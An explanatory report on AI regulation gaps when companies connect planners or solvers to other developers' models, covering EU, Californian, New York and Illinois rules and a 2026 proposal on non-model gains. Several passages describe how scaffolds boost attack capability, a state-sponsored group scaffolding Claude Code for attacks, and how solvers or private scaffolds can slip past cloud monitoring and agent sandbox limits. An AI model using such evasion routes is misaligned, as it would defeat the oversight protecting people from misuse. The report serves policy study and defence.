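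Under the rules in force at the end of 2026, a company that adds a planner to another developer's model has almost no duty to test the combined system. In the European Union, that duty falls mainly on the model's developer, who may not know that the planner exists. The laws of California, New York and Illinois also regulate developers, and the models they cover depend on the computing power used in training, which adding a planner does not increase.

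### The company's duties in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and it becomes a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product may be the provider of the system. In the example, the developer provides the model and the small company probably provides the system.

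Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties depend on what its system is for, and not directly on how capable the system is. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses in areas such as law enforcement, employment and critical infrastructure. A tool for testing an ordinary business's network would normally fall outside these areas, and raising its success rate from 10% to 60% doesn't change its category. If the tool talks to its users, the provider has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI. The Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation apply to everyone. The European Commission confirms that the Act contains no obligations for systems outside all of these categories.

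A new use could change a company's obligations. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, points out that a company whose modification makes a system high-risk may become the provider of the modified system. The company would then need a risk management system, logs and human oversight, among other things.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules so that technical standards could be ready first (Mayer Brown, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the areas listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments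 "more cosmetic than real". People who find the Act too weak have a similar complaint, because a later deadline doesn't make the high-risk category depend any more on what a system can do.

### Could the planner make the company a model provider?

The company would have much heavier duties if the law treated it as the provider of a modified model. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if a modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which for the most advanced models is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

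Connecting a planner uses no training compute, so the company is far below the one-third threshold. Companies that train a model to use tools will usually stay below it too. Toolformer's extra training would have had to be about 500 times larger to reach it. CodeSteer trains a small separate model to guide GPT-4o and leaves GPT-4o itself unchanged, so the modification of GPT-4o would count as zero.

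The principle and the test conflict here because the principle is about capabilities, which the planner improves a great deal, while the test is about compute. The Commission justifies the test by saying that a modification large enough to meet it can be expected to change a model significantly. That is a good reason to cover large modifications, but it doesn't show that small ones are harmless.

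A lawyer could therefore argue that the company meets the principle even though it fails the test. The argument would probably lose, because the guidelines deal separately with companies that integrate a model into a system, and connecting a planner looks much more like integration than modification. But the question isn't completely settled. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

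In one unusual case, the company could become a model provider without doing any training. If the developer first supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, but the company then built the model into a product and sold it there, the Commission would treat the company as the model's provider. This would apply even if the product were a simple chatbot with no planner.

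### What the model's developer has to do

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations has such capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

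These duties are binding. A code of practice from July 2025, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. The chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but signatories recognise that their risk assessments should cover other software into which the model may foreseeably be integrated.

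Before release, signatories have to test the model with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and the code lists scaffolding and tools among the methods. Testers must be able to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers the signatory is worried about. The tests must also match the way people will use the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". This covers integrations planned for the model, and known integrations of similar models if the signatory can't rule out the same use of its own. CheckMate's design is public, so a developer would find it hard to argue that adding a planner was unforeseeable.

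Signatories also include a safety margin, or safety buffer, that accounts for weak elicitation and "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk, but gives no figure.

Adding a tool to a model after release can require a new assessment. Signatories to the code send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities through "access to additional tools" and in its integration into AI systems. A calculator is unlikely to qualify, but a planner that raises the success rate of network attacks from 10% to 60% might, particularly if the developer had relied on the lower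 figure.

The deadline depends on who adds the tool. If the developer offers the planner to its own customers and this triggers an update, it must complete a full new assessment before making the change available. If the small company adds the planner, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and access to tools haven't changed.

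A developer can only react to a planner it knows about. The code's suggested ways to find out include user feedback, analysis of the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of public forums and software repositories. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the scaffold has to send the model the planner's results as text, which the developer could detect in its records. But it would have to test the combination itself to learn how often the attacks succeed. If the company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no such records.

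The small company knows most about the planner, but the code does not require it to report what it knows. Signatories agree to cooperate with companies that build on their models and to tell those companies where they can report serious incidents. A developer could require more in its contract with the company, such as notice before the company connects certain tools.

Tools can also affect which models the rules cover. The European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in whether it designates the model as a systemic risk. This would let the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. However, the Commission describes its thinking about AI agents as preliminary. A designation would also give new duties to the model's developer, not to the company with the planner.

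Enforcement has only just begun. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

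### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states have similar laws. Each applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train the most advanced models, and adds further duties for large developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits required from 1 January 2028 |
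| Makes a company a frontier developer | Training a frontier model | Training a frontier model | Training a frontier model |
| Makes a developer "large" | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Covers a company that only connects a planner | No | No | No |

The laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, and revenue to determine which developers have the most duties. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Illinois law follows California's, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. New York originally also used compute to identify large developers but later switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE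 Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Some later changes to a model count towards the compute total. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists them as "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law counts the computing power a modification uses, not the capability it adds, so a planner connected without training would add nothing to the total, even though "other material modifications" sounds broad enough to include it.

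The small company is therefore outside all three laws and has no duty under them to test its system, publish anything about it or report an incident. This is especially clear for New York, where companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

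The developer's obligations are less clear. In New York, it has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the same trigger in Illinois, and California also has it. If the developer added the planner to its own product, it would have to decide whether that was a substantial modification. California requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they make this decision, so two developers could decide differently about the same planner. A planner that a customer connects probably doesn't trigger a report, since the developer hasn't released a modified model.

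The three laws mention other software to narrow the developer's responsibility. They address catastrophic risks, which in California means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three definitions of catastrophic risk exclude harm that also involved other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

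When a model is used with a planner, whether this exclusion applies could depend on a comparison that CheckMate's study lacked, between the planner alone and the planner with the model. If attackers succeed 50% of the time with the planner alone and 52% with the model added, the developer could reasonably say that its model contributed little. If they succeed 5% of the time with the planner alone and 60% with both, the model clearly made a material contribution, perhaps by turning messy information about the network into facts that the planner could use. The definitions give no percentage, so cases between these two would be hard to decide, and a developer that never ran the comparison would have little evidence either way.

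The text of California's law, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed" if they do. The finding does not mention companies that make a large model more capable by adding a tool.

### What the developers promise

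OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. The companies write these documents themselves and revise them often, so the wording of the 2025 versions may no longer apply. All three 2025 versions provided for testing more than the model alone, but they differed on when to test again.

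OpenAI's framework of April 2025 called for testing with the best scaffolds available, on a version of the model that rarely refuses. It applied to new frontier models and to agent systems that substantially advanced the frontier. A significant change in how OpenAI deployed an existing model could also require a new assessment, if the change made the earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT agent as a whole product, with its browser and code tools, fits this approach. The rule on reassessment is close to what the small company's planner would need, but it covered only OpenAI's own deployments.

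Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic considered what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolds, further training and expert prompts. The policy required a comprehensive new assessment if a model became much more capable, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used a fixed period because it had no good way to measure the effect of such improvements. This rule is easy to follow and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular tool. But if a powerful new planner appeared a week after an assessment, six months would be far too long to wait for the next one.

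In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models with scaffolds and other additions, so that the results would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with those models. The company promised regular testing, but a new tool outside the company did not automatically lead to a new test.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports about their testing against the EU code's rules on elicitation. It recorded practices including flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores that allowed five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Extra tokens and attempts can show more of what a model can do, but they don't replace testing the model with the right solver.

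These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the new state laws make some of them enforceable. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Illinois will require them to implement theirs from 2028. The laws list topics that a framework must cover but leave much of the substance to the developer. A company that doesn't retest after adding a major new tool could therefore be breaking the law, but only if it had publicly committed to do so. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, though signatories to the EU code have less room to do so because they have also agreed to more specific rules on tools.

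### For and against compute thresholds

Compute thresholds have advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance, so regulators can learn about the model early. Training compute is a single number, and checking it doesn't require experts to agree on what counts as dangerous. A threshold also spares most companies the expense of complying, because very few can pay for 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Those that can are likely to have the money and staff for serious safety tests.

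Lawmakers might want to protect small companies that add tools to models. Thousands of developers connect models to databases, calculators and solvers, mostly for harmless purposes. If each new connection required a full risk assessment, many would give up, and regulators would receive far more reports than they could read.

But a compute threshold can't detect a cheap improvement made after training. Consider a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, half of the EU's figure. If a solver gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on some task, it performs that task as well as a similar model trained with

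5 × 10<sup>24</sup> × 20 = 10<sup>26</sup>

calculations. The first model remains below every threshold, while the second reaches the level that California and New York use. The comparison holds only for that task, so the two models aren't equally dangerous in general, but someone who wants to misuse the system may care about only one task.

The objection is weaker for models above the compute threshold, because the threshold only determines which models a developer must examine, and the examination can still include tools, as it does under the EU code. The American laws specify testing in less detail, so they depend more on the developer's own framework. In both places, the main gaps are models below the threshold and tools that other companies connect after the developer finishes testing.

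Thresholds can also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations within a few years, and that many of these would no longer be among the most advanced. They recommended that the Commission update the figure and explore thresholds that account for capabilities.

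LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, but had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. A higher threshold would free older models from rules meant for the most advanced ones. Their developers would also no longer have to test them with new tools, even where a good solver could make an older model as capable as a newer one on a dangerous task. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but it would first have to find out what capabilities the solver had added.

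## A 2026 proposal to govern systems as well as models

A rule based on training compute does not account for a solver that somebody connects to the model later. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat this as one case of a wider problem. They argue that tests before a model's release become less informative as more of its capability comes from things people add afterwards. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper reports no new experiments, so its evidence comes from other people's work.

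Goemans and colleagues use the term "model-level governance" for the usual approach, in which a developer tests what a model can do and adds safeguards to match. This approach fails if the developer misses a dangerous ability, or finds one but can't guard against it. Missing an ability is more serious the more harm it can cause. The paper concentrates on discovering dangerous abilities.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already made the same basic complaint, that nearly every major regulation assumes progress comes mainly from larger training runs. Goemans and colleagues add a classification of the other sources of progress and a list of possible responses.

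### Three kinds of gain

They call improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains", and distinguish three kinds:

| Gain | What somebody adds | An example with exact computation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computing power while the model works on a task | The model writes and tests fifty formalisations instead of one |
| Systems gain | Tools, scaffolds, better prompts or narrow further training | A free constraint solver or planner |
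| Asset gain | Something the developer and testers can't obtain | A classified simulator or an unpublished dataset on pathogens |

A free solver and a classified simulator may work in much the same way, but a developer can test a model only with the solver. If the simulator's owner published it, it would become an ordinary systems gain. The categories also overlap. CheckMate's planner is a systems gain, and running CheckMate twenty times on the same target adds an inference gain. A solver's search doesn't fit any category well, because it uses computing power outside the model, which a count of the model's tokens doesn't include.

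Extra computation can help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. As evidence of this inference gain, Goemans and colleagues cite a small open-weight Qwen model that matched OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts at an answer. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters for misuse because developers have fewer ways to safeguard a model that people can download.

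More computation doesn't always help, though. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in the Claude Code scaffold, the length of the tasks it could complete barely changed.

The evidence for asset gain is the weakest. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Extrapolation can inflate such compute-equivalent gains, and this one comes from published studies, not classified data. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly estimate what restricted assets would add.

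### Big Sleep

The proposal's main example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google system that looks for security flaws in software. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, describes how Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro and tools including a code browser and a debugger, which runs a program and reports where it stops or crashes.

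The team gave the model a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes. The model formed a theory and adapted an existing test, but the test needed an extension that wasn't installed. It then searched the code for a built-in substitute and wrote a new test that crashed the program. SQLite used the value −1 as a special marker, but one function treated it as an ordinary list position and wrote to the wrong part of memory. The model's explanation was vague until it had a specific crash to explain. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

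Like a symbolic solver, a debugger gives a model exact feedback. The SQLite case doesn't show how much that feedback contributed, because the team reports no run without the tools. An earlier version of the system, described by Glazunov and Brand (2024), scored 1.00 on one set of security tests and 0.76 on another. The best scores in the benchmark's original paper were 0.05 and 0.24. These scores come from two separate studies, so differences other than the tools may have contributed to the very large gains.

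Goemans and colleagues call Big Sleep the first language-model agent to find a "zero day", a flaw the software's makers don't know about. Google Project Zero claimed only that this was probably the first public case of an agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. It also credited another team with finding a less serious fault in SQLite earlier that year.

Fuzzing, a conventional method that runs a program on many varied inputs, failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

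Big Sleep is also an awkward example for an argument about what developers can't foresee, since Google built both the model and the system. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and point to outside groups that built similar systems. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. That case fits the argument much better because an attacker built the scaffold, not the model's developer.

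The proposal concedes that most systems built on leading models don't advance the frontier of what AI can do. Standard tools and prompts are now so common that they don't change the assessment of the underlying model. A general-purpose solver may already count as a standard tool, since the main assistants routinely run Python. The proposal therefore matters most for unusual combinations, such as a planner with a well-chosen library of attacks.

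### A different test question

Developers have often tried to find the most a model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues call this maximum "an increasingly elusive target", because nobody can try every scaffold or pay for unlimited computation. They describe a shift towards asking what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time.

This question can change how much a solver seems to matter. Suppose an attacker can recognise a success, and each attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds independently with probability *p*. With a budget of *B* dollars, the chance of at least one success is

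1 − (1 − p)<sup>B/c</sup>.

In an invented example, each attempt costs $5 and a solver raises its chance of success from 2% to 10%. An attacker with $100 can make 20 attempts, so the solver raises their chance of succeeding at least once from 33% to 88%. An attacker with $10,000 can make 2,000 attempts and will almost certainly succeed either way. The solver therefore helps the poorer attacker more. But if an attempt has no chance of success without a solver, no budget is large enough, so the richer attacker needs the solver too.

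Some researchers already report results for a given token budget. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research gave models two million tokens per task, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex solved half of the security tasks that take human experts about three hours. A complete answer to the new question would also specify the attacker's skill, tools and deadline.

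The new question makes testing more manageable, but it requires developers to guess who the attackers are. If they test for a novice with $100 and a criminal group spends $100,000, the result will be falsely reassuring. The result also goes out of date when somebody publishes a scaffold that lets a novice do what previously required an expert. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may still be unable to anticipate everything others will get from their models.

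### Duties for system providers and large companies

The proposal would give some responsibility to any company whose system is much more capable than the model underneath it, such as the ten-person company that connects a planner to somebody else's model. That company can see the planner, the library of actions and the log of tool calls, so it can easily run the same tasks with and without the planner. It could then add safeguards, as model developers do. The model's developer could help by explaining which tools its tests covered.

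It would be hard to decide which companies this duty covers. Goemans and colleagues mention coding, cybersecurity and machine-learning research as critical areas, but they don't say how large a gain has to be. A company would also have to test its system to find out whether it has a duty to test it. A short screening test in the critical areas might solve this, followed by a full assessment only if the tool made a large difference. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government to define frontier models by relevant capabilities and update the definition over time. A similar definition for systems would help honest companies, but a criminal who builds a private attack system won't report it.

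Another option is to regulate large AI companies as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that a company's annual spending on AI research or computing power could determine whether the rules apply. They argue that training compute will become a worse guide to capability if more progress comes from methods that need less of it. One of their examples is "neurosymbolic reasoning", which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, similarly wants more focus on whether a company will cause catastrophic risks and less on whether one of its models is safe (*Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*).

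A large developer's review board could examine a solver together with the model, the product and the company's plans for both. It could require a new test before staff connect an unusually powerful planner, even if the model hasn't changed. But a rule based on spending would miss the ten-person company, just as a rule based on training compute does. Goemans and colleagues add that company-wide rules do little about open-weight models, may favour established firms and can lead to superficial compliance.

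### Limits on what agents may do

An agent's operator can limit its permissions. If the agent uses a solver, it makes sense to restrict the actions that follow from a solution more than the computation itself. A planner's route into a test network does no damage until an agent follows it. The operator could let the planner run freely but allow the agent to contact only addresses a customer has authorised.

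Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes limits of this kind on the company's own agents. The agents that scan Chrome's code run on locked-down machines without general internet access. A separate system intercepts every network request and allows only approved ones. The agents can't change the local system or open files outside the source code they are checking.

These limits depend on Google choosing to enforce them, and an attacker who controls the scaffold can remove them. Goemans and colleagues also discuss giving each agent a unique identity so that people can trace its actions. A website could then turn away agents without one, but it would first have to recognise that its visitor was an agent. A solver running on somebody's laptop can avoid such checks because it doesn't have to contact anyone.

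### Monitoring in the cloud

Many models run on computers rented from cloud companies. These companies could check who their customers are, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns in how much computing power they use. Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising when combined.

Suppose 10 of a cloud company's million customers are trying to misuse a model. A scanner detects nine of them but wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged customers are guilty. Suppose also that half of the guilty customers but only 1% of the innocent ones show a sudden jump in computing use. If the two signals are independent, flagging only customers who show both leaves about 4.5 guilty and 10 innocent customers on average. The guilty share of flagged customers rises to 31%, but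 the company now misses more than half of the guilty customers.

Solvers make this kind of monitoring harder. If a solver replaces thousands of attempts by the model with one short search, the jump in computing use may disappear. A legitimate security company might also trigger both alarms, because its work resembles an attacker's. Customers who run their own models on rented machines are even harder to monitor without exposing confidential data. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially realistic.

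Cloud companies also can't see what happens on other people's computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes limiting controls on computing power to specialised AI chips, and acknowledges that many risky capabilities will gradually become achievable without those chips. Most solvers run on ordinary processors and don't need specialised chips.

### Testing after release and preparing for failure

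A developer can keep testing a model after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching leaderboards, research papers, social media and public code for new ways to improve the model. If somebody publishes a planner that works well with it, the developer can connect the two and repeat the dangerous-capability tests. The developer may also detect misuse in the requests that pass through its servers. Anthropic discovered the Chinese group's campaign this way, because the group was using Anthropic's own service.

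Neither method detects a private scaffold around a downloaded model. Restricted assets are a separate problem, and Goemans and colleagues suggest addressing it through joint tests with national security agencies. These tests could show what a classified simulator adds, but the results might not apply to other assets.

The remaining measure, societal resilience, means reducing the damage when the other measures fail. Its advantage is that defenders don't need to know which model or solver an attacker used. For example, US policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from an AI system or a textbook, although an attacker might find a supplier that doesn't screen.

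Software companies can also repair flaws faster. Big Sleep is now one of the tools that check changes to Chrome's code every day, and Google reports that these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026. Two recent versions of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. But attackers can learn from each published fix where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they restart the browser. Google is testing two security releases a week and ways to update Chrome without a full restart.

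Big Sleep has also helped to stop a planned attack. Google Cloud reported in July 2025 that the company had combined the agent with threat intelligence to find an SQLite flaw that attackers were about to exploit. This was partly an asset gain for the defenders, because the intelligence wasn't public.

### Should anyone restrict solvers?

If a solver makes a harmful task feasible, restricting access to solvers could stop a novice who depends on a ready-made product. A provider could also refuse to run a solver for a suspicious customer, with little inconvenience to anyone else.

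As a general policy, however, licensing solvers would achieve very little. Z3, OR-Tools and SymPy are free, run on an ordinary laptop and are already widely distributed. People use them to plan deliveries, check computer chips and do mathematics homework. A licence would burden all of these users, while anyone with bad intentions could keep an old copy or download one from another country.

A model without a solver can also write its own program to replace it. GPT-4o solved CodeSteer's Sudoku puzzles with ordinary programs, and on combinatorial problems Gemini 3.1 Pro's own search programs scored only 11 points lower than the programs it wrote using OR-Tools. Taking away Python as well would make the model useless for most programming.

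Restrictions on models may also push users towards alternatives. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on the platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The article suggests that American attempts to deny access may have accelerated this growth. Low prices could also explain much of it, but the argument is even stronger for solvers, because equally good alternatives are already free.

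Restriction is much easier to justify when the tool is scarce. The owner of a classified simulator or a dangerous dataset can still control who uses it, and few ordinary users would lose anything. The same may be true of a private library of working attacks. In CheckMate, the attack library seemed to matter at least as much as the planner.

### How much depends on the model

Published criticism of the paper is hard to find, but Goemans and colleagues discuss two objections, and other researchers' work is relevant to both. The more technical objection is that the base model still sets the limit on what a system can do. If so, testing and protecting the best models remains the most effective policy.

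The best evidence for this objection comes from coding agents. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) separated the model's effect from the scaffold's using 35 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each model had been run in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. Because there were only ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. A second benchmark gave a similar result, with 88% for the model and 8% for the scaffold.

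*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) uses the same leaderboard and estimates the effects of models and scaffolds together on overlapping runs. Model effects had the wider range, at 47.9 points against 37.6 for scaffolds. The raw scores seem to contradict this, because the median gap between best and worst was 15.6 percentage points when one model ran in several scaffolds and only 12.0 when one scaffold ran several models. But these gaps depend on which combinations people chose to submit, and a team that tries only a few similar models will find a small gap.

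Scaffolds matter more when cost is taken into account. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on several benchmarks and found that, at a given price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Many of these scaffolds had been designed for the benchmark they were tested on, so the results probably overstate their advantage on other tasks. On one benchmark, the same change of scaffold helped some models and harmed others.

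These studies compare working scaffolds with one another, rather than a model with and without a solver. Gundlach and colleagues note that many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline that couldn't call tools. A solver could therefore still have a very large effect on a particular task, even if the average effect of scaffolds is small.

In reply to the objection, Goemans and colleagues argue that non-model gains matter even if the best model sets the upper limit, because more people can reach a dangerous level below that limit as capability becomes easier to obtain. This is a good answer, but it makes their claim more modest. It supports extra attention to cheap systems and open-weight models, but not less attention to the strongest models. Goemans and colleagues agree that the new measures should add to model-level governance, not replace it.

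### Are the alternatives premature?

The other objection is that the alternatives are costly, intrusive or unworkable. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that it would be risky to start preparing only after model-level governance has failed, and they don't claim that every measure is ready. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show which measures to fund first, and they give no cost estimates.

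Some critics reject the focus on capability altogether. The computer scientist Ion Stoica made this objection in a Fortune article titled *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026). The comparison works well for an ordinary solver, which has many harmless uses, but less well for a system that can do great damage quickly, because governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone commits a crime with them.

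The strongest argument for preparing now is that time may be short. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) suggests that the best open-weight models may be only quarters, rather than years, behind the leading proprietary ones. Controls on developers and cloud companies may therefore delay wide access to a dangerous capability only briefly, and the delay helps mainly if defenders use it to repair software and screen orders.

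Google, the authors' employer, has an interest in the outcome. It develops models, so it could benefit if more responsibility moved to the companies that build on them. But it also builds systems and rents out cloud computers, and under the proposal it would have to do more in both roles.

The measures differ so much in how hard they are to adopt and how far they intrude on people's privacy that there is little reason to accept or reject them together. A developer can test a model with a newly published solver without a new law or any access to customers' data. Large-scale cloud monitoring would intrude on millions of people and still miss a solver run on a laptop, so it needs much better evidence before anyone builds it.
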